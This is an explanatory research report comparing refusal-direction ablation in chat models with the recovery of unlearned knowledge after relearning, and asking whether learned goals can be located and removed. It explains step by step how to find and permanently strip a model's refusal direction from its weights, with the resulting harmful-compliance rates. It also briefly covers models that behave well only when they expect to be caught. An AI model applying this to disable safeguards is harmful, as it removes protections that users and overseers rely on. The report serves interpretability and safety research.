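# Removing refusal with one direction, and the return of unlearned knowledge: what each says about locating a model's goals

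## The two findings and the terms needed to compare them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training automatically adjusts billions of numbers inside it, and nobody writes down which facts it should hold, what should make it refuse a request, or what outcomes its behaviour should tend to produce. To find or remove such things in a trained network, researchers have to intervene on it and observe what changes. In 2024, two groups did this and got results that seem to conflict.

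Chat models, which are language models trained to converse and follow instructions, normally refuse harmful requests. The first finding comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared a model's average internal state on harmful requests with its average state on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a single direction in the many-dimensional space of the model's internal states. When they erased that direction while the model ran, it mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless requests as well. They found such a direction in each of 13 openly available chat models.

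The other result concerns unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some specified knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took models that had gone through unlearning and trained them again on some of the lost facts. Then they asked about other lost facts, ones that nobody could work out from the first batch. Most of the answers came back. The unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining, for facts that the model had picked up in its original training. (This is a ratio of two accuracies, and the test was multiple choice, where guessing alone earns some of the marks. It isn't the share of the lost accuracy that returned.)

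People usually infer from the refusal result that a single direction means a single place of control, so anyone who finds it can switch the behaviour off. In the relearning result, by contrast, the ordinary route to the answer had stopped working, yet the answer returned without anyone teaching it, which suggests that the network may have had a spare route or a second copy all along.

Neither result fully supports the inference drawn from it. If removing the direction stops refusals on a set of test requests, then refusal of those requests depends on the direction, but some other request might trigger refusal by another path. Knowledge that returns after unlearning could come from a second copy, but it could also come from a single intact copy whose output was blocked. Deeb and Roger conclude only that unlearning hid most of the information rather than removing it. The two results also concern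 different things, a decision to decline and a body of facts, so both accounts could be true of the same network.

### What the interventions change

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. These parts don't replace the vector. They read it and add their output to it, so that for one token

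$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. It has one vector per token, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next token.

The numbers in the residual stream are activations, which the model computes anew for each piece of text and then discards. Weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Any knowledge a model has before it receives text must therefore be in its weights. The refusal experiment interfered with activations, whereas unlearning and relearning both change weights, which is one reason to compare the two results carefully.

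A direction is a unit vector $\hat r$ in a model's activation space. The number $\hat r^{\top}x$ measures how far an activation $x$ extends along it. Many researchers suspect that networks encode features as directions, so that one such number tracks, for example, how positive a passage is. Directional ablation sets this number to zero and leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to $\hat r$ unchanged.

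A single direction isn't confined to a single place in the network, because many heads and MLPs in many layers can write along it and many others can read from it. Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction at every layer and every token. Their intervention therefore covers about as much of the network as possible, though it changes only one dimension among thousands.

Training sets a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its factual knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into a chat model, and part of that work is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Relearning is fine-tuning an unlearned model to see whether it recovers knowledge that the new examples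 don't contain.

Unlearning methods usually use a forget set, which is text containing what the model should lose, and a retain set, which is text containing what it should keep. Without a retain set, a method could score perfectly on forgetting by ruining the whole model. In one of Deeb and Roger's tests, the forget set listed twentieth-century events with their years, and the retain set was general educational text from the web.

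### Control, storage and removal

People comparing the two findings tend to merge three questions: where someone can control a behaviour, where the network stores the content behind it, and whether anyone can remove that content permanently. Answering one does little to answer the others.

An internal variable gives control over a behaviour if changing the variable changes the behaviour. Such a variable is a causal handle. Calling it a bottleneck is a much stronger claim, because it means that every route to the behaviour passes through it. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) describe a pattern of reasoning that they find across interpretability research, including the refusal paper, in which researchers guess a location, edit the activations there, and count a change in behaviour as evidence that the behaviour is located there. They tested this pattern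 on truthfulness. A small group of attention heads looked special, and the best possible edit to those heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning the whole model did. But the same procedure often worked just as well on randomly chosen heads, and several heads were each enough on their own.

So a successful edit can identify one place where a model's behaviour can be changed without showing how many other places would work. This applies only partly to refusal, because Wang and Veitch trained their edits to produce the behaviour they wanted, and a trained edit may succeed almost anywhere in the model. Erasing something the model already computes instead tests whether the model normally depends on it. But erasing the refusal direction still doesn't show whether that direction holds the "content" of refusal or only carries a signal that other parts of the model produce and interpret.

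Even for plain facts, the place where a model stores information can differ from the best place to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing on statements such as "Paris is in France". They scrambled the model's input for the subject so that it lost the answer, then restored the internal state at one stretch of layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact. The correlation between this recovery and the success of editing the fact at the same layers was close to zero. The choice of layer mattered a great deal to the edit's success, but for reasons almost unrelated to where the fact seemed to be stored.

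A fact may have more than one location. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that the parameters holding a fact depend partly on the format of the task that uses it. This is redundancy, meaning that two or more internal routes or stores can each support the same behaviour, and it provides some independent evidence for the "spare route" reading of relearning. In a related effect, self-repair, other parts of a network compensate immediately for a missing one, without further training.

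Removing knowledge or a trait from a model can mean suppressing it or erasing it. If it is suppressed, it is still in the weights, but something stops it from being expressed. If it is erased, nothing is left in the weights, and getting it back takes as much training as learning it the first time. A library that wants a book out of circulation has similar options. It can strike the book from the catalogue, so that readers stop finding it although it is still on the shelf, or it can pulp the book. A reader at the desk can't tell which happened, but the library can, because restoring a catalogue entry is much easier than replacing the book. Redundancy would be a second copy on another floor, which survives the pulping of the first.

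Relearning uses this difference in cost. If one rule keeps a whole section out of the catalogue, anyone who gets the rule lifted for the sake of a few titles gets the rest back too. Deeb and Roger give the underlying idea a precise form. Take a question that nobody could answer by general reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and let $Y$ be the true answer. An unlearning procedure $U$, applied to weights $\theta$, has removed the fact only if

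$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Had history gone the other way, the weights after unlearning should be no different, chance variation aside. The test works better in one direction than the other. Knowledge that returns was certainly there, but knowledge that stays away may only be better hidden, and Deeb and Roger concede that their method could miss facts that a network hid separately, each in its own part.

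Others define removal by the training data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for procedures whose result matches a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Because training involves chance, the match is between distributions. If $D$ is all the training data and $F$ the forget set, the procedure should yield the same distribution over models as training on $D \setminus F$. Much of what is called unlearning does not meet this standard. They class gradient ascent, which increases the model's error on the forget set, as suppression, and Deeb and Roger tested a version of this method.

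Retraining from scratch is expensive, and it doesn't guarantee that a model can't produce the unwanted content. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him, since models generalise beyond their examples. The paper also warns against thinking of a model as a database with entries to delete. The library comparison has the same weakness, since no one has found a part of a network that holds one piece of knowledge and nothing else. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, accordingly treats suppression as the more practical aim and full, irreversible erasure as hard to guarantee.

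Ordinary forgetting does not amount to erasure either. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes models that learned facts one after another until they could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier ones. The original training had made the models assign more probability to true statements of those facts, and much of that increase remained. When asked about them, the models mostly produced the newest fact instead.

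### Goals, and the wish to delete one

A goal is more complex than refusing a request or knowing a date. It is an outcome that a model's behaviour tends to bring about across varied situations, however the network implements it. The variation matters because a habit can look like a goal as long as nothing changes. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, recall a classic test from animal psychology in which experimenters move the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops running to the old place, rather than continuing out of habit, shows evidence of a goal because it has combined what it seeks with new knowledge of where things are.

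Behaviour of this kind does not reveal the internal process that produces it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. They reserved the word "optimizer" for a system that searches among options and scores them by an objective "explicitly represented within the system". To compare the two findings, this report uses the slightly looser notion of an explicit goal representation, which is an identifiable internal variable that specifies the goal, so that changing it redirects the behaviour. A model could have a goal without such a variable if the tendency were spread over many small dispositions that happen to favour the same outcome.

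*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different networks can realise the same goal. If so, there may be no goal to locate. The paper supports this with an experiment on many tiny networks, each trained on one of two tasks, where a classifier could not tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The argument should be taken seriously, but the experiment is weak support for it. A failure to identify tasks from the weights of tiny networks is little evidence about whether someone could find a goal in the activations of one large model and check the guess with interventions.

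At least one such search has partly succeeded. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model a list of sub-tasks and found a small set of attention heads whose outputs specified the next sub-task before the model began to write it. When they transplanted those outputs into a prompt in another programming language, the model carried out the same operation in that language's syntax. This fits the definition of an explicit representation well. But when they cut those heads off from the description of the task, the model could still largely do it, through what they call redundant pathways. Its performance collapsed only when they cut off a larger set of heads. An explicit representation of a goal therefore need not be the only representation of it. The prompt had also just stated these goals, and the model could read them again at every step. A goal that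 came from training has no such text to reread, and may work quite differently.

A model's behaviour doesn't always show which goals it learned in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, warn of a worse possibility. Training on human feedback rewards a model for appearing harmless, and a capable enough model could learn to behave well whenever it predicts that people would catch it misbehaving. Passing more behavioural tests would then prove little. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that there is no established method for attributing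 goals to such systems, and they recommend examining internal representations alongside behaviour.

Someone checking a model before release would therefore like to find the internal variable that specifies an unwanted goal and delete it. The refusal result makes this sound feasible, but the relearning result suggests that the goal might come back the next time anyone fine-tunes the model. What do the two findings imply about whether a goal learned in training can be located and permanently removed?

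## How removing one direction stops a model refusing

Arditi and colleagues began by searching for a "refusal circuit", the particular attention heads and neurons that turn a harmful request into a refusal. According to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the post that previewed their paper in April 2024, the search gave them the rough outlines of a circuit but not much insight. They then hypothesized that many different harmful requests raise the same internal signal, and that the model refuses whenever that signal is high. If so, erasing the signal should stop the refusals, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests too.

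### Finding the direction

The researchers took 128 harmful instructions from public safety-research datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. They ran the model on each instruction and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the few tokens that chat software inserts between the user's request and the reply. By then the model has read the whole request but written nothing, so a decision to refuse may well show up there.

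For each layer $l$ and each of these token positions $i$, they averaged the recorded vectors over the harmful instructions to get $\mu_i^{(l)}$, averaged them over the harmless instructions to get $\nu_i^{(l)}$, and subtracted:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}.$$

This method is called difference-in-means. Averaging mostly cancels out variation in topic, length and wording between requests, leaving whatever differs systematically between the two sets. That could be the model's intention to refuse, its recognition of harm, or something with no ordinary name. Arditi and colleagues make no claim about which it is, and use "refusal direction" as a convenient label.

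A difference of averages can always be computed, even when it is useless. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that such a vector controls a behaviour more reliably when the individual activation differences point in a similar direction and when the two groups of activations are well separated along the line between their averages. Refusal seems to be a favourable case. When Arditi and colleagues plotted the activations, a single axis separated harmful from harmless requests, and after a certain layer that axis matched the difference of the averages.

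The method gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token position, so a 32-layer model with five such tokens has 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They kept the one whose removal suppressed refusal most, provided that adding it could induce refusal and that removing it hardly changed the model's predictions on harmless requests. They also excluded candidates from the last fifth of the layers. Close to the output, a direction may represent little more than words such as "I cannot", and removing it might only stop the model from writing those words. In a separate check, they found that removing their chosen directions did more than block stock phrases.

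The researchers chose the vector on one set of instructions and measured its effect on another, so the selection alone can't explain the result. But they showed only that each model has a suitable direction. Most of the 160 candidates might have much less effect.

### Removal and addition, with numbers

To remove the direction, they first scale $r$ to length one, which gives $\hat r$. They then replace each activation $x$ with

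$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x.$$

Multiplying $\hat r$ by the number $\hat r^{\top}x$ gives the part of $x$ that lies along the direction, and the formula subtracts that part.

Suppose that a residual stream had three dimensions instead of thousands, with a harmful average of $(5,4,1)$ and a harmless average of $(2,0,1)$. The difference is $r=(3,4,0)$, which has length 5, so $\hat r=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$. Now take a harmful request whose activation is $x=(6,3,2)$. It extends along the direction by

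$$\hat r^{\top}x = 0.6\times 6 + 0.8\times 3 + 0\times 2 = 6,$$

so the part to subtract is $6\hat r=(3.6,\,4.8,\,0)$, and the result is $x'=(2.4,\,-1.8,\,2)$. As a check, $0.6\times 2.4 - 0.8\times 1.8 = 0$. Two of the three coordinates have changed, because the direction is at an angle to the axes, but the activation has lost only one thing, its position along that line.

For addition, which is simpler, Arditi and colleagues add the original vector $r$, at its full length, to the activations at the layer where they found it. Suppose a harmless request has activation $(1,\,0.5,\,3)$, with a component of 1 along the direction. Adding $r$ moves the activation to $(4,\,4.5,\,3)$ and raises that component to 6, about the same as the harmful request's.

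Adding the direction changes the model's activations at every token, but at only one layer. Removing it requires changing them at every token and every layer, because a later part of the network could otherwise write the direction back.

### What happened in the 13 models

The 13 models came from five families of openly available chat models (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters (weights). To test removal, Arditi and colleagues used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that covers ten categories of harm. They checked each reply for phrases typical of refusals, and they also ran it through Llama Guard 2, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. They needed both checks because a damaged model might write gibberish, which would pass the first check simply because it contained no refusal phrases.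 In every model, removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and produced many replies that Llama Guard 2 classified as unsafe.

The addition test used 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, and the models began refusing them. In an example from the preview post, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list five books on machine learning and gave the kind of moral justification typical of a refusal, saying that listing them would be unethical and could cause harm.

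The change in behaviour comes from removing the refusal direction in particular, rather than from disrupting the model in general. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) compared it with random directions in a model that takes spoken requests, measuring on a logarithmic scale how strongly the model leaned towards opening its reply with a refusal instead of an agreement. Removing the refusal direction at layer 16 shifted this measure by about 7.1, while removing random directions never shifted it by more than 0.02.

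The 13 models all date from 2024 or earlier, and refusal may work differently in newer ones. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers, and found that this reasoning could switch the model from complying to refusing, or the reverse. In such a model, the decision may not yet be settled just before the reply, where Arditi and colleagues looked for it.

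### What the two interventions test

Removing the direction tests necessity. If refusals then stop, the model needed the direction to refuse those requests. Adding it tests sufficiency, because any refusals that appear show that the direction was enough to produce them in that setting. Both conclusions depend on the test conditions. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ablation (removal) as suggesting necessity "on a distribution", meaning for the kind of input tested, and steering (here, addition) as suggesting sufficiency "in a context".

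The same logic applies to a doorbell. If cutting a wire silences the bell, the button can't ring it without that wire, but a visitor can still knock. If holding a battery to the bell makes it ring, current is enough to ring it, but this doesn't show how the button normally sends the current or whether there is a second button at the back door. Adding a direction has the same weakness, because it supplies the signal directly and skips whatever computation normally produces it.

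Something can also be sufficient without being necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simplified network in which several carriers each hold enough signal to flip a decision. Inserting the signal through any one carrier flips the decision, but removing any one changes nothing because the others remain. The addition result for refusal, on its own, leaves this possibility open. The removal result makes it unlikely for the test requests, because a second signal outside the direction, if strong enough by itself, should have kept the model refusing.

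However, the experiment can detect only a spare refusal signal elsewhere in activation space, not spare ways of producing the same signal. Suppose that twenty attention heads all write to the refusal direction, and that any five of them would be enough to cause a refusal. Erasing the direction everywhere removes what all twenty write to it, so the result would look the same as if there were only one head. If some other part of the network compensated by writing more strongly along the same direction, the ablation would erase that too.

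*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example of what this kind of evidence supports. An intervention on the activations supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect will extend to new ways of getting round refusal. In the terms used earlier, Arditi and colleagues found a causal handle without showing that it was a bottleneck.

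### One line that many components write to

Components in different parts of the model can contribute to a single direction, because the residual stream is a running sum of their outputs. In the small example, the activation $(6,3,2)$ might be the sum of $(3,1,2)$ from an attention head in an early layer and $(3,2,0)$ from an MLP several layers later. The first extends 2.6 along $\hat r$ and the second 3.4, for a total of 6.

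In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) measured how many components contribute in four more recent models. In each model, they found the layer where erasing the direction from the residual stream worked best. They then looked for a small set of attention blocks and MLPs in earlier layers such that erasing the direction from their outputs instead would have the same effect. Between 28% and 48% of the earlier components were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect. In Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini, the set had eleven components across nine layers.

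Siu and colleagues read this as evidence that refusal is not diffuse, which is fair in comparison with the whole network. But eleven components in nine layers are still far from being a single location. In some models, components outside these sets also wrote to the direction. When the team erased the direction only from the components they had left out, refusals stayed almost unchanged in two of the models, but some disappeared in Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-4B.

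In the smallest Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. They then appended an adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to make a model comply, to harmful requests. Much of these heads' attention moved from the request to the suffix, and they contributed far less to the refusal direction. The experiment covers only one model and one suffix, but unlike ablation, it shows the model's own refusal signal falling as the model stopped refusing, without anyone editing the activations.

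Researchers agree less about where the signal comes from. Arditi and colleagues found that in base models, which have had pretraining but no chat training, harmful and harmless requests already separate along the direction taken from the corresponding chat model. This suggests that refusal training connected an existing signal to refusing. Reblitz-Richardson extracted one direction from the base version of OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and another from the finished chat model. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.155. This was about twice the similarity in a matched control, so the base model had something related, but most of the final direction was new. Both results can hold because a new direction may still capture enough of an old distinction to separate the two kinds of request.

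### The same effect from a change to the weights

So far the removal has been something done to activations while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues show that a one-time edit to the weights does exactly the same thing. Each component ends with a matrix $W$ that turns its internal result $h$ into the vector $Wh$, which it adds to the residual stream. They replace the matrix with

$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W.$$

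The component now writes

$$W'h = Wh - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}(Wh),$$

which is its old output with the part along $\hat r$ removed. They make this change to every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that turns tokens into their first vectors. (Where a component also adds a fixed vector, that vector needs the same treatment.) Every term in the sum now has nothing along $\hat r$, so the sum has nothing along it either. In the example, removing the part along $\hat r$ from $(3,1,2)$ and from $(3,2,0)$ and then adding the results gives $(2.4,\,-1.8,\,2)$, the same vector as before.

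This equivalence weakens one of the contrasts between the refusal and relearning experiments, since both can involve permanent changes to the weights. But removing refusal still isn't erasure, because the edit only stops the network from writing along one direction. It doesn't change the parts that identify what a request is about, or any information about harm that they carry in other directions. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing the direction from OLMo-3 ended its refusals on the test set but hardly affected its judgements about right and wrong.

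Arditi and colleagues tested whether removing the direction harmed the models' general ability. On standard tests of knowledge, scientific reasoning and school mathematics, most models scored about the same as before. But scores consistently fell on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which a chat model may normally be reluctant to discuss, so the drop may be a direct effect of the removal rather than a sign of general damage.

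The damage to other abilities isn't always so small. When Siu and colleagues erased the direction from every earlier component, three of their models lost less than two points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but Phi-4-Mini lost 22 points, and 28 on school mathematics. Restricting the edit to the components that mattered, and to about half the dimensions, kept 93% of the effect on refusal and brought both losses under two points, so the full edit had been removing much more than refusal from that model.

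One cause of such damage may be the choice of zero. In the small example, the average harmless request has a component of 1.2 along the direction, so setting that component to zero in every activation moves even ordinary requests away from their normal position. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that nothing guarantees the resulting vector is meaningful to the network. In one model that was not a standard transformer, the ablation produced nonsense. "Affine" means linear with an offset, and the paper uses the level of harmless requests, instead of zero, as the natural reference point on the line.

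### The refusals that remained in Llama 2

Arditi and colleagues also tested the weight edit on HarmBench, a benchmark for comparing methods of getting past a model's refusals. The benchmark's rules require each model's default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The edited Llama-2 7B carried out 22.6% of the harmful requests with the system prompt and 79.9% without it. For the edited Llama-2 13B, the figures were 6.9% and 61.0%. The system prompt made little difference to the Qwen models.

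A failed attempt on HarmBench isn't always a refusal, because a confused or evasive answer also counts as a failure. But the edited model could evidently do most of the tasks without the system prompt, so the gap must come from the prompt rather than from damage caused by the edit. Llama 2's default prompt is unusually explicit about safety and tells the model not to include harmful, unethical or dangerous content. A model that has lost its trained reaction to harmful requests may still follow a written instruction to avoid harmful content, just as it would follow an instruction to answer in French.

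If that explanation is right, Llama 2 has at least two routes to declining, one through the refusal direction and one through ordinary instruction-following. Alternatively, the system prompt may move the decision to a different direction, which averages taken without the prompt would miss. The data don't show which explanation is correct. In either case, the model continued to withhold harmful answers while its position along the refusal direction was exactly zero, so that direction can influence whether Llama 2 refuses, but the model can also refuse without it.

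## How many mechanisms lie behind refusal

The refusals that remained in Llama 2 leave open whether other directions also control refusal. Answering this requires a search for other directions, because difference-in-means gives only one vector per layer and token, no matter how many others would have worked just as well.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for refusal directions. They started from a random vector and adjusted it so that adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the resulting directions worked about as well under ablation as difference-in-means directions, and reduced TruthfulQA scores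 by about 40% less on average. So part of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw on that test probably came from other things mixed into the averaged direction rather than from the loss of refusal itself.

The team then looked for whole regions of such directions. They took $N$ perpendicular unit vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ and considered every mixture

$$r=a_1b_1+\dots+a_Nb_N,\qquad a_i\ge 0,$$

apart from zero. These mixtures form a cone. With three vectors, it looks like the corner of a room, with the vectors running along the three edges. None of the coefficients can be negative, because subtracting a refusal direction would work against refusal. The optimisation aimed to make every mixture control refusal, and it found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested. But as the dimension grew, the weakest directions in a cone became less effective, and this happened sooner in small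 models.

A cone of refusal directions doesn't by itself show that refusal has several mechanisms. The cone's edges are perpendicular, but they can still affect each other, because a later layer can read one direction and write along another. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the activations' component along the other also shrank in later layers.

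They therefore introduced a stricter condition. Two directions $u$ and $v$ are *representationally independent* if ablating either one leaves the other as strongly expressed as before. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the normal activation at layer $l$, and let $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ be the activation there when $v$ is ablated throughout the network. Then, at every layer,

$$\cos(x^{(l)},u)=\cos(x^{(l)}_{-v},u)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(x^{(l)},v)=\cos(x^{(l)}_{-u},v).$$

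The team trained directions to meet this condition approximately, and found several that were independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Ablating any one of them stopped far more refusals than ablating a random direction, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together stopped more refusals, and ablating four stopped more than ablating the difference-in-means direction. The team concludes that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

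But a refusal may need several of these mechanisms at once. If ablating either of two directions stops a refusal, that refusal needed both. Suppose a model refuses when three signals add up to more than 7, and each signal is 3. Removing any one lowers the total from 9 to 6, which stops the refusal. All three would pass as refusal directions, yet none is a backup for the others. If the threshold were 5, removing one signal would still leave the total above it, so researchers would have to remove two. The number of directions they have to remove therefore depends partly on how far the total is above the threshold.

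It is also unclear how separate the directions are. Wollschläger and colleagues used the same target replies to optimise all of them, and had produced those replies by ablating or adding the difference-in-means direction. The new directions were therefore trained to imitate the original one's effect, and the team acknowledges that shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The model might also never normally use a direction found by training. To check this, they optimised text suffixes to make the model comply while suppressing one of the independent directions. These succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. Input text can evidently affect the direction, but this doesn't show that the model relies on it for ordinary requests.

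### When one direction is not enough

If some models are well above the threshold, removing one direction from them should do little. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports something like this in Qwen3, a family of models that reason in text before they answer. Winninger removed the difference-in-means direction from each model's weights and counted how often the edited model gave harmful information on HarmBench. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 20% of requests to 80%. After the same edit, the rate was 51% at 4 billion parameters, 7% at 8 billion and 6% at 14 billion.

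Winninger also extracted several directions at once by finding those along which a harmfulness classifier's output changes fastest. Removing five of these raised the figure to 73% in the 8-billion-parameter model but only 19% in the 14-billion-parameter one. Removing up to ten random directions did not change how often either model refused.

Size alone is unlikely to explain this, since Arditi and colleagues found effective single directions in models of up to 72 billion parameters. The model's reasoning may matter more. Winninger took the directions from the end of the prompt and, as with GPT-OSS-20B, the model may not have decided whether to refuse by then. The 14-billion model's general knowledge score also fell after the edits, which Winninger couldn't explain, so some of its failures may be confused answers rather than refusals. Winninger also warns that scores can change with the automatic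 judge, or even with the instructions given to the same judge.

The extra directions behave differently from the first. When Winninger added each direction to harmless requests in the 8-billion-parameter model, the main one induced refusals. The next induced some but soon made the model write nonsense, and the other three did little or nothing. The extra directions may carry something that refusal needs but that can't cause refusal alone. They could also be parts of the main signal that the first extraction missed.

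### Eleven kinds of refusal and one control

Models decline requests for many reasons other than harm. A question may lack a necessary detail, or a user may ask a text-only model to transcribe a recording. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of eleven kinds of non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven kinds concern safety or policy, including mistaken refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The other four concern requests that are incomplete, cannot be answered definitively, exceed the model's abilities, or treat the model as a person.

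Joad and colleagues give 0.4 to 0.6 as the typical cosine similarity between these directions in Gemma, but the values range from −0.06, between mistaken refusals and incomplete requests, to 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. Sampling noise alone doesn't explain the differences, since directions from separate samples of the same kind had similarities of about 0.95 or more.

Adding the directions still had much the same effect. The team tested each one on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. In Gemma, adding any of the eleven directions made the model refuse at least 92% of the harmful requests and 93% of the harmless ones. The other two models behaved similarly, with exceptions such as the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusals at about 50%. Rates this close to 100% can hide differences in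 how strongly the directions promote refusal. When the team added them at about a third of the original strength, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of the harmless requests, depending on the direction.

The directions also affected how the model refused. For a question about stealing money from an old lady, one direction produced the reply that the model was an AI and could not steal. Another produced a complaint that the request made no sense, and several produced moral objections.

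A small example shows how such different directions can act as one control. Suppose that a model refuses when the first of an activation's three coordinates is high, and that the other two affect only the wording. Let the directions for two kinds of refusal be

$$\hat r_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,1,0)\quad\text{and}\quad \hat r_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1,0,1).$$

The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but adding either one, scaled to length 10, raises the first coordinate by about 7.1. The model refuses equally readily in both cases but words the refusal differently.

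Ablating one direction does not have the same effect as ablating the other. For a request of the second kind, with activation $(6,0,6)$, ablating $\hat r_1$ gives $(3,-3,6)$. Half of the refusal signal remains, so the model may still refuse. For a request of the first kind, with activation $(6,6,0)$, the same ablation leaves nothing. The average of the two directions points along $(2,1,1)$. Ablating it turns $(6,0,6)$ into $(0,-3,3)$ and $(6,6,0)$ into $(0,3,-3)$, which removes the refusal signal from both, because averaging strengthens the component the two directions share relative to the components where they differ.

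Finding that steering in different directions has similar effects is weak evidence of how many mechanisms lie behind refusal, and ablation is more informative. For small changes to an activation, there is generally some direction that raises the probability of refusal fastest, and any other direction less than 90 degrees away from it will raise the probability too. That would be true even if refusal were spread across the whole network.

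When Joad and colleagues ablated a direction derived from safety data, Gemma still refused 0% to 15% of the requests in the seven safety and policy categories, all of which it had refused before. In the other four categories, Gemma still refused 34% to 45%, and Llama and Qwen still refused 11% to 49%. Some of these remaining responses may not be refusals in the usual sense. For example, a model can't transcribe a recording it hasn't received, even after the direction is ablated. The automatic judge also counted some requests for clarification as refusals when human annotators disagreed about them.

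The paper's evidence for a common component is a direction built from mixed examples. In its main results, ablating this direction stopped 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. But these numbers match the best results from other selections of examples in its appendix. Directions that mixed the eleven kinds evenly averaged only 35%, 38% and 46% over five random draws. In Gemma, ten of the eleven directions from single kinds stopped 4% of refusals or fewer, including one built from general safety data. Even Gemma's best direction stopped only 41% of refusals unrelated to safety. A common component probably exists, since some directions work broadly, but an average over a few dozen examples often fails to capture it.

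Joad and colleagues also looked for shared parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each kind of refusal in Gemma, they listed the 1,000 features whose activity differed most between refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones. Almost 900 features appeared on all eleven lists, while some of the rest corresponded to particular topics or styles of refusal. The overlap may be exaggerated because ten of the eleven comparisons drew harmless requests from the same pool, so any peculiarity of that pool would show up in all ten. The lists may also miss some parts, since the paper cites refusal features that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones.

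The mechanism behind a refusal appears to depend less on language than on the reason for refusing. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes a defence against this kind of removal, cites evidence that the refusal direction transfers from one language to another.

### Recognising harm without refusing

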